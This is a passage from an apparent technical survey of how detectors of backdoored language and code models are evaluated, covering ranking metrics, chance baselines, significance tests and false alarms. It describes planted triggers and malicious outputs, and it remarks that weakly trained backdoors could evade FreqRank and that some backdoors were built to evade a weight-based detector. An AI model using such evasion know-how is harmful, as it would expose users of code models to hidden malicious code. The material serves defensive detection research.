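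| System B | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

A has the better MRR, but its users read further down the list on average. FreqRank's results contain a milder case of the same reversal. On code generation, the malicious string came first in 73 of 100 lists from CodeGemma and 69 of 100 from CodeLlama, and it was always in the top five for both. CodeGemma has the higher MRR, 0.84 against 0.82, but a reviewer would read slightly more strings with it, 148 in a hundred cases against 146, because more of its remaining hits were in third or fourth place. A gap of two strings is well within chance and isn't a good reason to choose either model, but it shows that the two measures can disagree on real lists as well as constructed ones.

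The example reflects an objection about scales of measurement. An ordinal scale only ranks things from better to worse. On an interval scale, equal differences also stand for equal amounts, which a mean requires. A fall from first place to second lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, and so does a fall from second place to the bottom of an infinitely long list. Fuhr considers it implausible that these losses are equal, so he classes the measure as ordinal and allows only the median, though he concedes that the median would produce many ties. It would be useless for FreqRank because the malicious string came first in more than half of the cases for each of the nine models, so every median rank is 1.

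Sakai (2020), in *On Fuhr's guideline for IR evaluation*, and Moffat (2022) disagreed with Fuhr. In *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, Moffat (2023) sums up their shared position that researchers may turn ranks into any numbers that reflect how people use the list. For example, an evaluator might have reason to think that users value a relevant result in one position a certain number of times as much as in another. The scores then measure usefulness, and the ranks behind them need not be evenly spaced. On this view, the equal losses in Fuhr's objection are a claim about users, which may be true or false, and do not break any rule of arithmetic.

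The reply seems right as far as it goes, but anyone who reports an MRR still has to justify how steeply it discounts lower ranks. A person searching the web may well lose interest quickly, so that a second-place result is worth only half as much as a first. But a developer reviewing five short strings needs only a few more seconds to read three of them instead of one, and this does not reduce the value of finding a backdoor by two thirds. For a ranking detector, the mean number of strings read is easier to defend than the MRR because it measures how much the reviewer has to read.

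### Mean first rank

Fuhr proposes dropping the reciprocal and averaging the ranks themselves. He calls the result "mean first relevant"; in fault localization the usual name is mean first rank:

mean first rank = (sum of r over all cases) / (number of cases)

Lower values are better, and 1 is perfect. A value of 3 means three times the reading effort of a perfect list. The figure is easy to interpret, but it has two drawbacks for ranking detectors.

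The mean first rank requires a rank for every case. The ranks of FreqRank's 885 hits add up to 1,312, but the 15 misses have no published rank. If the malicious string was sixth in every miss, the mean is 1.56, and if it was tenth, 1.62. If the string was absent from the list, the evaluator has to choose a rank for it. Entering 100 for each miss would give a mean of 3.12, about twice as high, though the lists would be the same. The figure of 1.54 strings read avoids this problem because the count stops at five.

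The other drawback is that a single very bad rank can outweigh all the others. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how bad a rank can be. They study language models that act as classifiers, for instance by labelling a film review as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor in a small model so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" made it call negative reviews positive, and the phrase worked on every test review. They then tried to recover the phrase by scoring candidate triggers on how strongly each pushed the model from the correct answer towards "positive".

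The true trigger ranked 1,892nd among the three-word candidates. Those above it included strings such as "effectively Genuine beautifully", made up largely of words that would push any sentiment classifier towards a positive answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, the first candidate scored 0.9990 and the true trigger 0.9883, so all 1,891 candidates ranked above the trigger were within about 0.01 of it. A rank alone does not show how close the scores are.

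An invented test of 100 cases shows how one such case affects an average. Detector A ranks the malicious item first 99 times and 1,892nd once. Detector B ranks it sixth every time.

| | hit@5 | MRR | Median rank | Mean first rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99% | 0.99 | 1 | 19.9 |
| Detector B | 0% | 0.17 | 6 | 6.0 |

Mean first rank favours detector B, even though B never places the malicious item in its top five suggestions. The top-five rate (hit@5) ranks the two detectors correctly, but it treats ranks 6 and 1,892 alike. If an improved detector moved the item from 1,892nd place to sixth, hit@5 would not change, even though a reviewer who reads five suggestions would then need to read only one more to find it.

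How much the difference matters depends on how the ranking is used. Li, Yang and colleagues build long triggers by extending the best single tokens, and the token "seriously" ranked 830th by the same score. Keeping that many candidates at each step would take too much computing, so their search would have dropped it. They fixed this by adding a penalty for candidates that push the model's internal state in the same direction as ordinary positive reviews. "Seriously" rose to second place, and the previous leader, "Effective", dropped to 2,354th. A top-five rate would register that improvement, since it turns a miss into a hit.

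Some papers divide the rank by the number of items to make results on large and small programs comparable. In fault localization this is the EXAM score, the share of a program's statements that a developer examines before reaching the faulty one. This score can make a poor rank look good. The model's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so 830th place gives a score of 2.8%, even though that result was no use to the search.

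Mean first rank and the top-five rate also disagree in published comparisons. *FLIMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several tools on 395 faulty versions of Java programs from Defects4J. One tool, SBFL, ranks code by which passing and failing tests run it. Another, BLMu, makes small changes to the program and observes how the test results change.

| Method | Faults in first place | Faults in the top five | Mean first rank |
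|---|---|---|---|
| SBFL | 37 | 127 | 51.85 |
| BLMu | 55 | 123 | 35.24 |

SBFL does slightly better than BLMu in the top five but much worse on the other two measures. A developer who always checks five places has little reason to prefer either, but one who checks only the first, or who keeps going until she finds the fault, would do better with BLMu. The mean ranks are so high that positions far below the fifth must account for most of the average. Liu and colleagues give no mean first rank for the two tools in their comparison that use a language model to read the code, so those tools can't be compared on this measure.

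### FreqRank's points for finding the trigger

Borana and colleagues use a separate scoring system for FreqRank's search for the trigger. They made pools of 50 inputs that had led a model to write the malicious string, and between 10% and 100% of each pool were clean inputs that had produced the string without the trigger. From each pool they drew between two and ten inputs, ran FreqRank on them and noted where the trigger came. They repeated each draw ten times and awarded points:

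- 3 points if the trigger ranked first
- 2 points if it ranked second
- 1 point if it ranked third, fourth or fifth
- 0 points otherwise

The maximum total over ten draws is 30, and the paper counts a total above 15 as accurate isolation of the trigger. It gives no reason for the point values or the cut-off.

Like the reciprocal rank, this system assigns a value to each place, and it is somewhat more generous below the first. Second place is worth two thirds of a first instead of half, and fifth place a third instead of a fifth. The trouble comes from adding the points up and then applying a single pass mark, as these invented results show:

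| Ten draws | Points | Above 15? | hit@1 | hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 first places, 4 misses | 18 | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| 8 second places, 2 fifth places | 18 | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| 5 first places, 5 misses | 15 | No | 50% | 50% |
| 10 places from third to fifth | 10 | No | 0% | 100% |

The first result passes even though the trigger is missing from the top five in four of ten draws, while the last fails even though the trigger is in the top five in every draw. A reviewer who reads five suggestions would prefer the last result, but the scoring system ranks it lowest. Two results with the same 18 points can also differ by 40 percentage points in their top-five rate. A pass guarantees only that this rate is at least 60%.

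This affects how to read one of the main claims in *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM*, that four inputs are enough to isolate the trigger even when half of the pool is clean. Because a candidate has to occur at least twice, a draw with fewer than two triggered inputs cannot reveal the trigger. Four inputs drawn at random from a pool of 25 triggered and 25 clean ones have about a 70% chance of including at least two triggered inputs. Even a flawless ranking method would therefore find the trigger in only about seven draws out of ten on average. If it ranked the trigger first in those seven, it would earn 21 points and pass comfortably.

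A similar limit applies to the claim that the method still works when 80% of the pool is clean. Such a pool holds only ten triggered inputs, and a draw of ten, the largest that Borana and colleagues tried, includes at least two of them about 65% of the time. The ranking itself may still be close to the best possible with so few inputs, and a user who fails can draw again. But "isolates the trigger" suggests a more dependable method than one that, at these settings, would miss the trigger in about 35% of draws even if it ranked perfectly.

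## Comparing a top-five rate with chance and with other rankings

A detector that ranked its candidates at random would still put the malicious string in the top five some of the time, and often if the list were short. The 98% figure therefore needs to be compared with the top-five rate of a random order, or of a simpler rule, on the same lists.

### The score of a random order

Suppose a list has N candidates, of which R match the malicious string. A random order is equally likely to put any set of k candidates in the first k places. There are C(N, k) such sets, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The case is a miss only if all k come from the N − R candidates that don't match, and there are C(N − R, k) ways for that to happen. The chance level is therefore

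chance hit@k = 1 − C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

With one match, this simplifies to k/N. The table gives the chance level of a top-five rate:

| Candidates on the list | One match | Two matches | Three matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 78% | 92% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

FreqRank lists at most ten strings, so the first row applies when the list is full and includes the malicious string. If the list has six strings and one match, chance rises to 83%. The number of matches depends on the matching rule and on how the tester treats near-duplicates. If three of the ten strings came from the malicious line and all three counted, a random order would score 92%, only about six points below FreqRank's 98%.

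Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, rescale the hit rate so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1:

adjusted hit@k = (hit@k − chance) / (1 − chance)

Applied to FreqRank's 900 cases, with ten strings on every list, this gives:

| Matches on each list | Chance hit@1 | Adjusted hit@1 | Chance hit@5 | Adjusted hit@5 |
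|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.66 | 50% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.61 | 78% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.56 | 92% | 0.80 |

The hit rate of a random order also varies by chance. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2025), which applies the same model of a random ranking to a different score, therefore derives that score's variance as well as its average. For a hit rate over 900 lists with three matches each, the standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points. FreqRank's 98.3% is about seven standard deviations above the chance level of 92%, so luck cannot explain it even under the most generous count. Hoyt and colleagues propose reporting this distance, in standard deviations, as a score. But it grows with the number of test cases, so it is better evidence that a ranking beats chance than of how useful the ranking is.

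Knowing the chance level can also expose a faulty test. In *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a test of product recommendations in which each list had one correct item and 30 others. The program stored the correct item first and used a stable sort, so the correct item won every tie. One scoring method had a top-ten rate of 99.97%, but this fell to 35.3% when the researchers broke ties by a rule unrelated to storage order. That is just above the chance level of 32.3% (10/31). They recommend shuffling the candidates before sorting and checking that the result stays the same. A ranking detector needs the same check if it is tested by adding a malicious string to a prepared list of harmless ones.

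### Pool size and sampled pools

The ten strings on FreqRank's list have already passed the length cut. The full candidate pool is every distinct substring that at least two outputs share, and Borana and colleagues do not publish its size. If it held 100 strings, one of them malicious, five random picks would include the malicious one 5% of the time. Comparing FreqRank with a random shuffle of the final ten tests only the sort by frequency, while comparing it with random picks from the whole pool tests the entire procedure.

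Top-five rates from pools of different sizes are not comparable, because chance falls as the pool grows. Hoyt and colleagues work on link prediction, in which a program fills in the missing part of a fact, such as the country a city belongs to. Their datasets have between 14 and about 40,000 possible answers. A random order would put the right answer in the top ten 71% of the time on the smallest dataset and 0.025% of the time on the largest. By mean reciprocal rank, one model appeared to do better on the smallest dataset than on a much larger one, but adjusting for chance reversed the order. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) also questions a claim that extra training data had improved a model's score, because the number of candidates depended on the size of the test set.

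Some researchers shrink the pool on purpose to save computing time. A full test of a recommender system has to rank the whole catalogue for every user, and *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) gives an example with 887,369 lists of 172,756 items each. A common shortcut is to rank the correct item against a small random sample of the others. Krichene and Rendle (2020), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, show that this can reverse the order of the methods. Their example has three recommenders, five test cases and a catalogue of 10,000 items:

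| Recommender | Ranks of the correct item in the full catalogue | hit@10, full catalogue | hit@10, against 99 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0% | 40% |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 20% | 57% |

Recommender A never puts the correct item in its top ten, but gets a perfect score on the sampled lists. An item in 100th place has 99 items above it, about 1% of the catalogue. A random sample of 99 items includes only about one of these on average, so the correct item typically comes second. The top ten of a sampled list corresponds roughly to the top 900 of the full list.

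Repeating the test with new samples does not remove the error, because it is a bias, not random noise. Krichene and Rendle found that sampled scores on real film ratings would have identified the worst recommender as the best. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* compared three models, and the one that came last on the full catalogue came first with 100 sampled items.

A simple correction scales the rank back up before computing the score. If the correct item has rank s among m sampled items, its estimated rank in a catalogue of n is 1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m. Second place among 99 sampled items becomes an estimated rank of 102 out of 10,000, far outside the top five. In Krichene and Rendle's experiments, the corrected scores identified the true order more often but varied more from sample to sample. They advise against sampling wherever a full ranking is possible.

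Harder distractors make the test more realistic. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) draws its distractors from the top 200 results of an existing recommender and gives every method the same candidates. It includes only users whose correct item was in those 200, so its results do not cover cases where the recommender failed to retrieve the correct item.

FreqRank has to rank the malicious string against other strings that the model kept repeating, which makes the comparison realistic. A benchmark that hid one malicious line among 99 lines from unrelated programs would be much easier. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) warns that small random pools make high top-ten rates easy to reach, especially for methods designed around such pools, which can do badly in realistic conditions.

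### Sorting by length alone

A random order is a low bar. Borana and colleagues also tested a simpler ranking that sorts the strings by length and skips the sort by frequency. It put the malicious string first in 33.1% of cases, against 69.1% for FreqRank. The averages for each task, calculated from their published results, show where frequency helps:

| Task | Length of the malicious string | First place, length only | First place, FreqRank |
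|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 12 characters | 22% | 64% |
| Code generation | 12 characters | 15% | 67% |
| Code summarization | 24 characters | 62% | 76% |

Sorting by length accounts for most of the ranking's success in summaries, where the malicious string is a whole sentence. In code, the malicious string is a short line, so longer boilerplate easily outranks it. For CodeGemma's code generation, length alone put it first in 10 of 100 lists, no better than ordering ten strings at random. Sorting by frequency makes FreqRank useful on the two tasks where the backdoor inserts code.

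The published comparison of FreqRank with sorting by length alone covers only first place, so it does not show how much frequency adds to FreqRank's 98% top-five rate. If both methods start from the same filtered strings, their top-ten rates must be equal, because both rank the same ten longest strings and differ only in the order. FreqRank's top five included the malicious string in 885 of 900 cases, so sorting by length alone must put it in the top ten at least 98.3% of the time.

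Its top-five rate could be almost anything from 33% upwards. The rate would be about 62% if the malicious string, when listed but not first, were equally likely to be in any place from two to ten. Borana and colleagues could calculate the real figure from the lists they already have. Their claim that FreqRank is "35-50% more effective" than other defences also refers to first place. It reflects FreqRank's leads of 36 percentage points over length alone and 49 over RAP, a flagging detector they adapted for code models.

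### The number of mutants

A detector that queries the model more often has more evidence, so a fair comparison gives each method the same number of responses. The length-only ranking uses the same ten outputs as FreqRank, but RAP compares only two.

FreqRank's average top-five rate rises steadily from 80.8% with three mutants per input to 98.3% with ten. On the third-party model, whose malicious string is 56 characters long, it scored 100% even with three.

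The number of mutants also determines how far the hit rate can exceed the attack success rate. If each of n mutants sets off the backdoor with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the malicious string appears in at least two outputs, the minimum for a candidate, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The second term is the probability that no output contains the string, and the third that exactly one does. The table applies the formula to the weakest of the nine backdoors, which succeeded on 76.6% of triggered inputs, and to a much weaker, hypothetical one:

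| Mutants | Attack succeeds 76.6% of the time | Attack succeeds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 22% |
| 5 | 99% | 47% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 74% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 85% |

These are upper limits on the hit rate, and they are somewhat optimistic because some inputs probably resist the attack whatever snippet surrounds the trigger. With three mutants, the limit averages about 93% over the nine models. FreqRank's 80.8% is well below that, so most of its misses with three mutants probably come from the ranking or the length cut rather than from too few malicious outputs. Beyond five mutants, the limit is close to 100% for all nine backdoors, so any further improvement must come mainly from better ranking, as more outputs separate the malicious string from text that recurs only occasionally.

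More mutants also require more queries and time. The three base models took about 12, 14 and 19 seconds per response, so ten responses in sequence take two to three minutes per input, while three take less than one minute. For a fixed number of queries, ten mutants may not be the best choice. Suppose a customer can run 3,000 queries and 1% of the inputs contain the trigger. With ten mutants, the queries cover 300 inputs, three of them triggered, and FreqRank would score about three hits. With three mutants, they cover 1,000 inputs, ten of them triggered, for about eight hits. But the reviewer would have up to 5,000 suggestions to read instead of 1,500.

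### Confidence intervals and paired tests

A rate from the 100 cases for a single model is only approximate. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed rate p in n cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The more familiar formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 100%, as these results show:

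| Hits in 100 cases | Familiar interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 85.4% to 96.6% | 83.8% to 95.2% |
| 98 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |

The usual formula gives an interval that extends above 100% in the second row and has zero width in the third. The Wilson interval for a perfect score on 100 cases still includes the success rate of a detector that misses one case in thirty.

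Two detectors that run on the same cases need a different calculation, since a case that is easy for one is often easy for the other. McNemar's test ignores the cases on which both succeed or both fail, and uses only those on which they disagree. In this invented example, detector A has 98 hits and detector B has 90:

| | B hits | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A hits | 90 | 8 |
| A misses | 0 | 2 |

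If the detectors were equally good, each of the eight disagreements would be like a coin toss. The probability that all eight would favour the same detector is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The separate Wilson intervals overlap (93.0% to 99.4% for A and 82.6% to 94.5% for B), so a reader who compared only those might wrongly think the test was inconclusive.

The totals alone do not determine the result. Detectors with 98 and 90 hits could also disagree on twelve cases, ten in A's favour and two in B's, and the probability would then be 3.9%. A paper should therefore publish all four counts, or the result for each case.

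When the detectors disagree in many cases, a simpler calculation is enough. If A alone succeeds in b cases and B alone in c cases, the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when the detectors are equally good. FreqRank ranked the malicious string first in 622 cases, and sorting by length did so in 298. Even if the two methods disagreed as often as those totals allow, the statistic would be about 119, so FreqRank is almost certainly better at ranking the malicious string first.

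Smaller differences are harder to judge from totals alone. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *MBFL-DKMR* that their fault-localization tool ranked 129 faults first, compared with 103 for Delta4Ms. This difference is statistically significant under McNemar's test only if both tools ranked at least about 30 of the same faults first. They probably did, since both work by making small changes to the program and rerunning its tests, but we can't confirm this from the totals.

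The same comparison shows why a researcher should rerun rival tools instead of copying their published scores. BLMu, another rival, ranked 85 faults first in this test but only 55 in the *FLIMs* study, although both used bugs from Defects4J.

### Behind the average

FreqRank's top-five rate differs considerably among the nine models:

| Base model | Code completion | Code generation | Code summarization |
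|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| CodeGemma | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 98% | 100% |

Nine of the 15 misses come from one model, Gemini with a backdoor for code completion. Its Wilson interval ends at 95.2%, and the intervals for the perfect scores begin at 96.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. A customer checking a similar model should expect a rate nearer 91% than 98%. The summaries, which have a longer malicious string, also raise the average. It would be 97.5% without them.

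The two versions of the paper's abstract show how much adding one base model can change the top-five rate. The abstract for the conference talk reports a rate of over 99% on six models, while the final paper reports 98% on nine. The six were almost certainly the CodeLlama and CodeGemma models, because their attack success rates average 80.9% in the final paper, the same figure as in the earlier abstract. Those six models account for four misses in 600 cases, and the three Gemini models added 11 in 300. The wider test is enough to explain the lower figure, so FreqRank need not have become worse between the versions.

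This also suggests how uncertain the 98% is as a forecast for a new model. Treating each of the nine models as a single observation gives a 95% range from about 96% to 100%, more than twice as wide as the range for 900 independent cases. Even this wider range is probably too narrow, because the models share a trigger and a dataset and are built from only three base models.

Averages can hide far larger differences when the attacks vary more. *HalluProbe* (2026) includes a test of STRIP, an older detector, on models that process both images and text. For one base model, STRIP caught an average of 60% of backdoored models across six attacks, but it caught 23 of 24 backdoored with an attack called BadNet and only 3 of 24 backdoored with a colour-based trigger.

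### How strongly the attacker trained the backdoor

An attacker also chooses how much poisoned data to use and how long to train on it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether this choice affects detection. They tested three detectors that flag whole models, using text classifiers. Two search for a phrase that makes the model give wrong answers, and the third looks for unusual statistics in the model's weights. The 2024 version of the paper reports that the three detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in a standard benchmark.

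They then trained backdoors at three intensities. Moderate training poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped once the attack worked 70% of the time. Conservative training also stopped at 70% but poisoned only 0.5% of the examples and changed the weights in smaller steps. Aggressive training took larger steps and made 200 passes through the data. Conservative and aggressive training both made the backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one case, the detection rate of the detector that examines weights fell from 100% to 0%.

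The failures have different causes. After conservative training, the true trigger works, but the model is less confident in the wrong answer, so the search may dismiss the phrase even if it finds it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, so similar phrases give the search no clues to follow. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further from their original values than in the examples the third detector learned from.

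FreqRank uses neither weights nor a gradual search, so these failures should not affect it. It is more likely to fail when the attack success rate is low, and other detectors that rely on a backdoor's effects show a similar pattern. *HalluProbe* found that detection rose and levelled off together with attack success over the first few passes through the training data. In *ConfGuard* (2025), the detector went from catching 0% of backdoored cases on one dataset to nearly 100% as the poisoned share of the training data grew to 15%.

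Two other studies found more stable results. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares a model's output with the predictions of a smaller, clean model, and it remained effective under both training methods tested. Both methods produced backdoors with high attack success rates, however, so the test provides little evidence about weak ones. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) provides better evidence, because its detector flagged every poisoned version of a small Llama model, including one whose trigger worked only 30% of the time.

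None of the nine backdoors in FreqRank's main test was weak. The models with two triggers had only 3% poisoned examples for each trigger, and FreqRank's top-five rate on them was still 97%. If an attack worked 10% of the time, however, the malicious string would appear in two or more of ten outputs in at most about 26% of cases, and even then, boilerplate that recurred more often would outrank it. An attacker who can accept a backdoor that works only occasionally might therefore avoid detection by FreqRank by training the backdoor less.

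## Why the top-five rate differs from accuracy on one flagged item

FreqRank's first-place rate of 69% and its top-five rate of 98% come from the same 900 lists. Which rate matters depends on how the list is used. A tool that deletes only the top-ranked string before the programmer sees the code would be right 69% of the time. If it deleted all five strings, it would usually remove four harmless ones as well as the malicious one. A person reading the list can check all five suggestions without deleting harmless code.

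FreqRank failed to rank the malicious string first in 278 cases. In 263 of these (95%), it ranked the string second to fifth, below some boilerplate.

### Two detectors that change places

A detector can be better than another at naming one item and worse at producing a shortlist. In this invented test, two detectors run on the same 100 cases:

| | First place | Second to fifth | Missed | hit@1 | hit@5 |
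|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Detector B | 40 | 58 | 2 | 40% | 98% |

A might be a narrow rule that either ranks an attack first or misses it completely. B might use a broad signal that appears in nearly all malicious text but also in some harmless text. A is clearly better with one guess, but B finds 28 more attacks with five.

These two rates don't show where B overtakes A. If all 58 of B's lower-ranked hits are in second place, B is ahead as soon as the reviewer reads two suggestions. If they are spread evenly from second to fifth, the detectors are about level at three suggestions, and if they are all in fifth place, A leads until the fifth suggestion. Reporting the count at every rank, as *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* does, lets readers find where one detector overtakes another.

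B can also require more reading. A reviewer who stops at the malicious string, or after five suggestions, reads 220 strings in 100 cases with A and between 166 and 340 with B. In the worst case for B, the reviewer reads about four extra strings for each extra attack found. A reviewer of short strings would surely accept this, but an automatic filter cannot read extra strings to find more attacks.

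### One token out of 49,152

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the detector looks for the trigger instead of the malicious output, and the main test is whether it ranks the trigger first. Khilar trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities and to correct users who suggest a wrong answer. The backdoored versions agree with the user if the prompt begins with a particular phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:".

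The detector subtracts the weights of a trusted model, fine-tuned from the same base, from the suspect model's weights and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It never runs the suspect model. The raw scores are of little use because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates each token's usual score from a few clean models and measures how many standard deviations the suspect's score lies above it. The output is the highest-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:", the output was "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

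Khilar counts a success only if the single flagged token belongs to the trigger phrase. A near-synonym fails, and so does a token found only in a decoy. Decoys are phrases such as "Quartz tally:" that share part of the trigger's wording, but Khilar trained the model to answer them honestly. Without decoys, a detector could pass by noticing that some opening phrase was special. Khilar also reports how often a trigger token is among the first five candidates, and calls this the "weaker question".

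On ordinary backdoors in two model families, the detector named a trigger token in 14 of 14 models. In a harder condition, where the signal lay deeper in the network than the detector normally looks, the two ways of scoring gave different results:

| Condition | First place | 95% range | Top five | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoors | 14 of 14 | 78% to 100% | 14 of 14 | 78% to 100% |
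| Harder condition | 4 of 8 | 22% to 78% | 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% |

The ranges are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts. With eight models, they are too wide to show whether the detector usually succeeds or usually fails in the harder condition. The uncertainty is greater than they suggest because the eight models use only four trigger phrases, each in two training runs.

A first-place miss can be a very small error. In an earlier test of 12 models, the detector returned an exact trigger token for ten. For the other two, it returned "Protocol" when the trigger contained "protocol". The five-token shortlist included a correct token for all 12. An auditor who saw "Protocol" would no doubt also try the lower-case word, so strict scoring understates the detector's practical value in these cases. Strict scoring is more useful with a trigger such as "Pelican dossier:", for which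 the detector returned "hawk" or "folder" under some conditions. "Folder" came from a decoy, and testing it would not have activated the backdoor.

The shortlist is "weaker" in a different sense from FreqRank's top five. A random order of ten strings has a 50% chance of placing a single malicious string in the first five. Five random picks from a vocabulary of 49,152 would include a correct token only about 0.04% of the time, even if four tokens of a trigger count as correct. Six successes in eight models are therefore very unlikely to be luck, however uncertain the exact rate is. A shortlist from such a large vocabulary is nearly as strong evidence that the detector has found something as a first place. It gives the auditor more candidates to check, but also more chances to find the trigger.

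Longer lists can also help against attackers who know how a detector works. Some backdoors that Khilar built to evade the detector always kept the trigger out of first place, but a list of ten tokens would have recovered it in one group of eight such models. Khilar doesn't present this as a solution, because a list of ten is a weaker claim than a single token and nobody has measured how often it would mislead an auditor about a clean model.

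### Second out of 512

A single flagged item can also be nonsense while the useful one ranks just below it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a detector that trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then scores other texts by how much the two models still differ. The difference should be large for texts related to a backdoor, because the clean model has had no chance to learn that part of the suspect's behaviour.

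The trigger for one of Haselhorst and colleagues' suspect models is an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, and the model responds by quoting the villain, Voldemort. The researchers had it write 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether any would hint at the trigger. A second language model judged only one to be related to the trigger, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire".

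The detector ranked this question second out of 512, behind the number "13427" and ahead of a line of arithmetic. The researchers consider both of those to be essentially noise. An auditor shown only the top-ranked text would have seen only that number. The case therefore fails under first-place scoring but succeeds under top-five scoring. A random order would put the question in the top five about 1% of the time.

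This is a single case, so it doesn't establish a rate, and it counts as a hit only under a generous matching rule. The question mentions Harry Potter without any sign of obsession, so it would not activate the backdoor. It is only a clue to the trigger, and an auditor would still have to guess that the topic mattered and try other prompts about it.

### False alarms

Both kinds of score considered so far, first-place and top-five, describe cases in which there is something to find. A flagging detector also has to deal with harmless items, and it can go wrong in two ways, by missing a malicious item or by flagging a harmless one. The table shows an invented detector that examines 10,000 outputs from a code model, 10 of them malicious:

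| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious outputs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless outputs | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

Four common measures use different parts of this table:

- **Detection rate**, or true-positive rate: the share of malicious outputs that the detector flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of harmless outputs that it flags, here 100 out of 9,990, or 1%.
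- **Precision:** the share of alarms that are correct, here 9 out of 109, or 8%.
- **Accuracy:** the share of all outputs that it classifies correctly, here 9,899 out of 10,000, or 99%.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when malicious items are rare. A program that never flagged anything would classify 9,990 of these outputs correctly. Its accuracy would be 99.9%, higher than the detector's. In the tests of CodeTracer, the detector of poisoned training data, 20 of 80,020 examples are malicious, so calling every example harmless would give an accuracy of 99.975%.

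A top-k hit rate is calculated only from malicious outputs. FreqRank's 900 cases were all triggered, so they include no benign outputs from which to calculate its false positive rate. The "FPR" column in *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* describes the backdoored models, not FreqRank. The paper also calls FreqRank robust to false positives, but this refers to the clean inputs in the pools for the trigger search.

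FreqRank lists suggestions whether or not a model is clean. If every list counts as an alarm, its false-positive rate and detection rate are therefore both close to 100%, and no experiment is needed to show this.

Haselhorst and colleagues' detector has a similar limitation. Their main test ranks 518 groups of prompts for each suspect, and they highlight groups that score in the top 5%. Even a clean model has about 26 groups in this range. An auditor can therefore use the range to decide where to look first, but not to determine whether there is anything to find. The researchers describe the output as a ranking for a human auditor, and warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

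### When malicious outputs are rare

How much a detector's false alarms matter depends on the base rate, the share of all outputs that are malicious. The invented detector above catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless outputs. Harmless outputs outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so in every 10,000 outputs, the detector correctly flags 9 malicious ones and wrongly flags about 100 harmless ones.

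For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the precision is

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The same detector would have a precision of 99% if half of the outputs were malicious, but its precision is 8% when one in a thousand is. For half of its alarms to be correct at that base rate, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one correct alarm to the 109. Axelsson made the general argument in 2000 about intrusion detection, the search for attacks in records of computer activity.

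A ranking detector does worse on the same 10,000 outputs. It gives the reviewer five suggestions for each output, or 50,000 strings in total, of which about 10 (one in 5,000) are malicious. The 98% top-five rate still holds for the ten lists from malicious outputs, but the other 9,990 lists look much like those ten.

The comparison slightly overstates the ranking detector's disadvantage. Someone reviewing a flagged forty-line function has to read all of it, so 109 alarms mean reading about 4,400 lines. Many of the 50,000 strings would also be repeats, which software could merge. Even so, reviewers would have far less to read with the flags.

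The two kinds of detector work better together, because flagging reduces the number of outputs to review and ranking shows where to look in those that remain. If a flagging detector selects 109 outputs and a ranking detector then lists five strings for each, the reviewer has 545 strings to read. About nine of these would be malicious, provided that the selected outputs are no harder to rank than the others.

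### A detector that reports both rates

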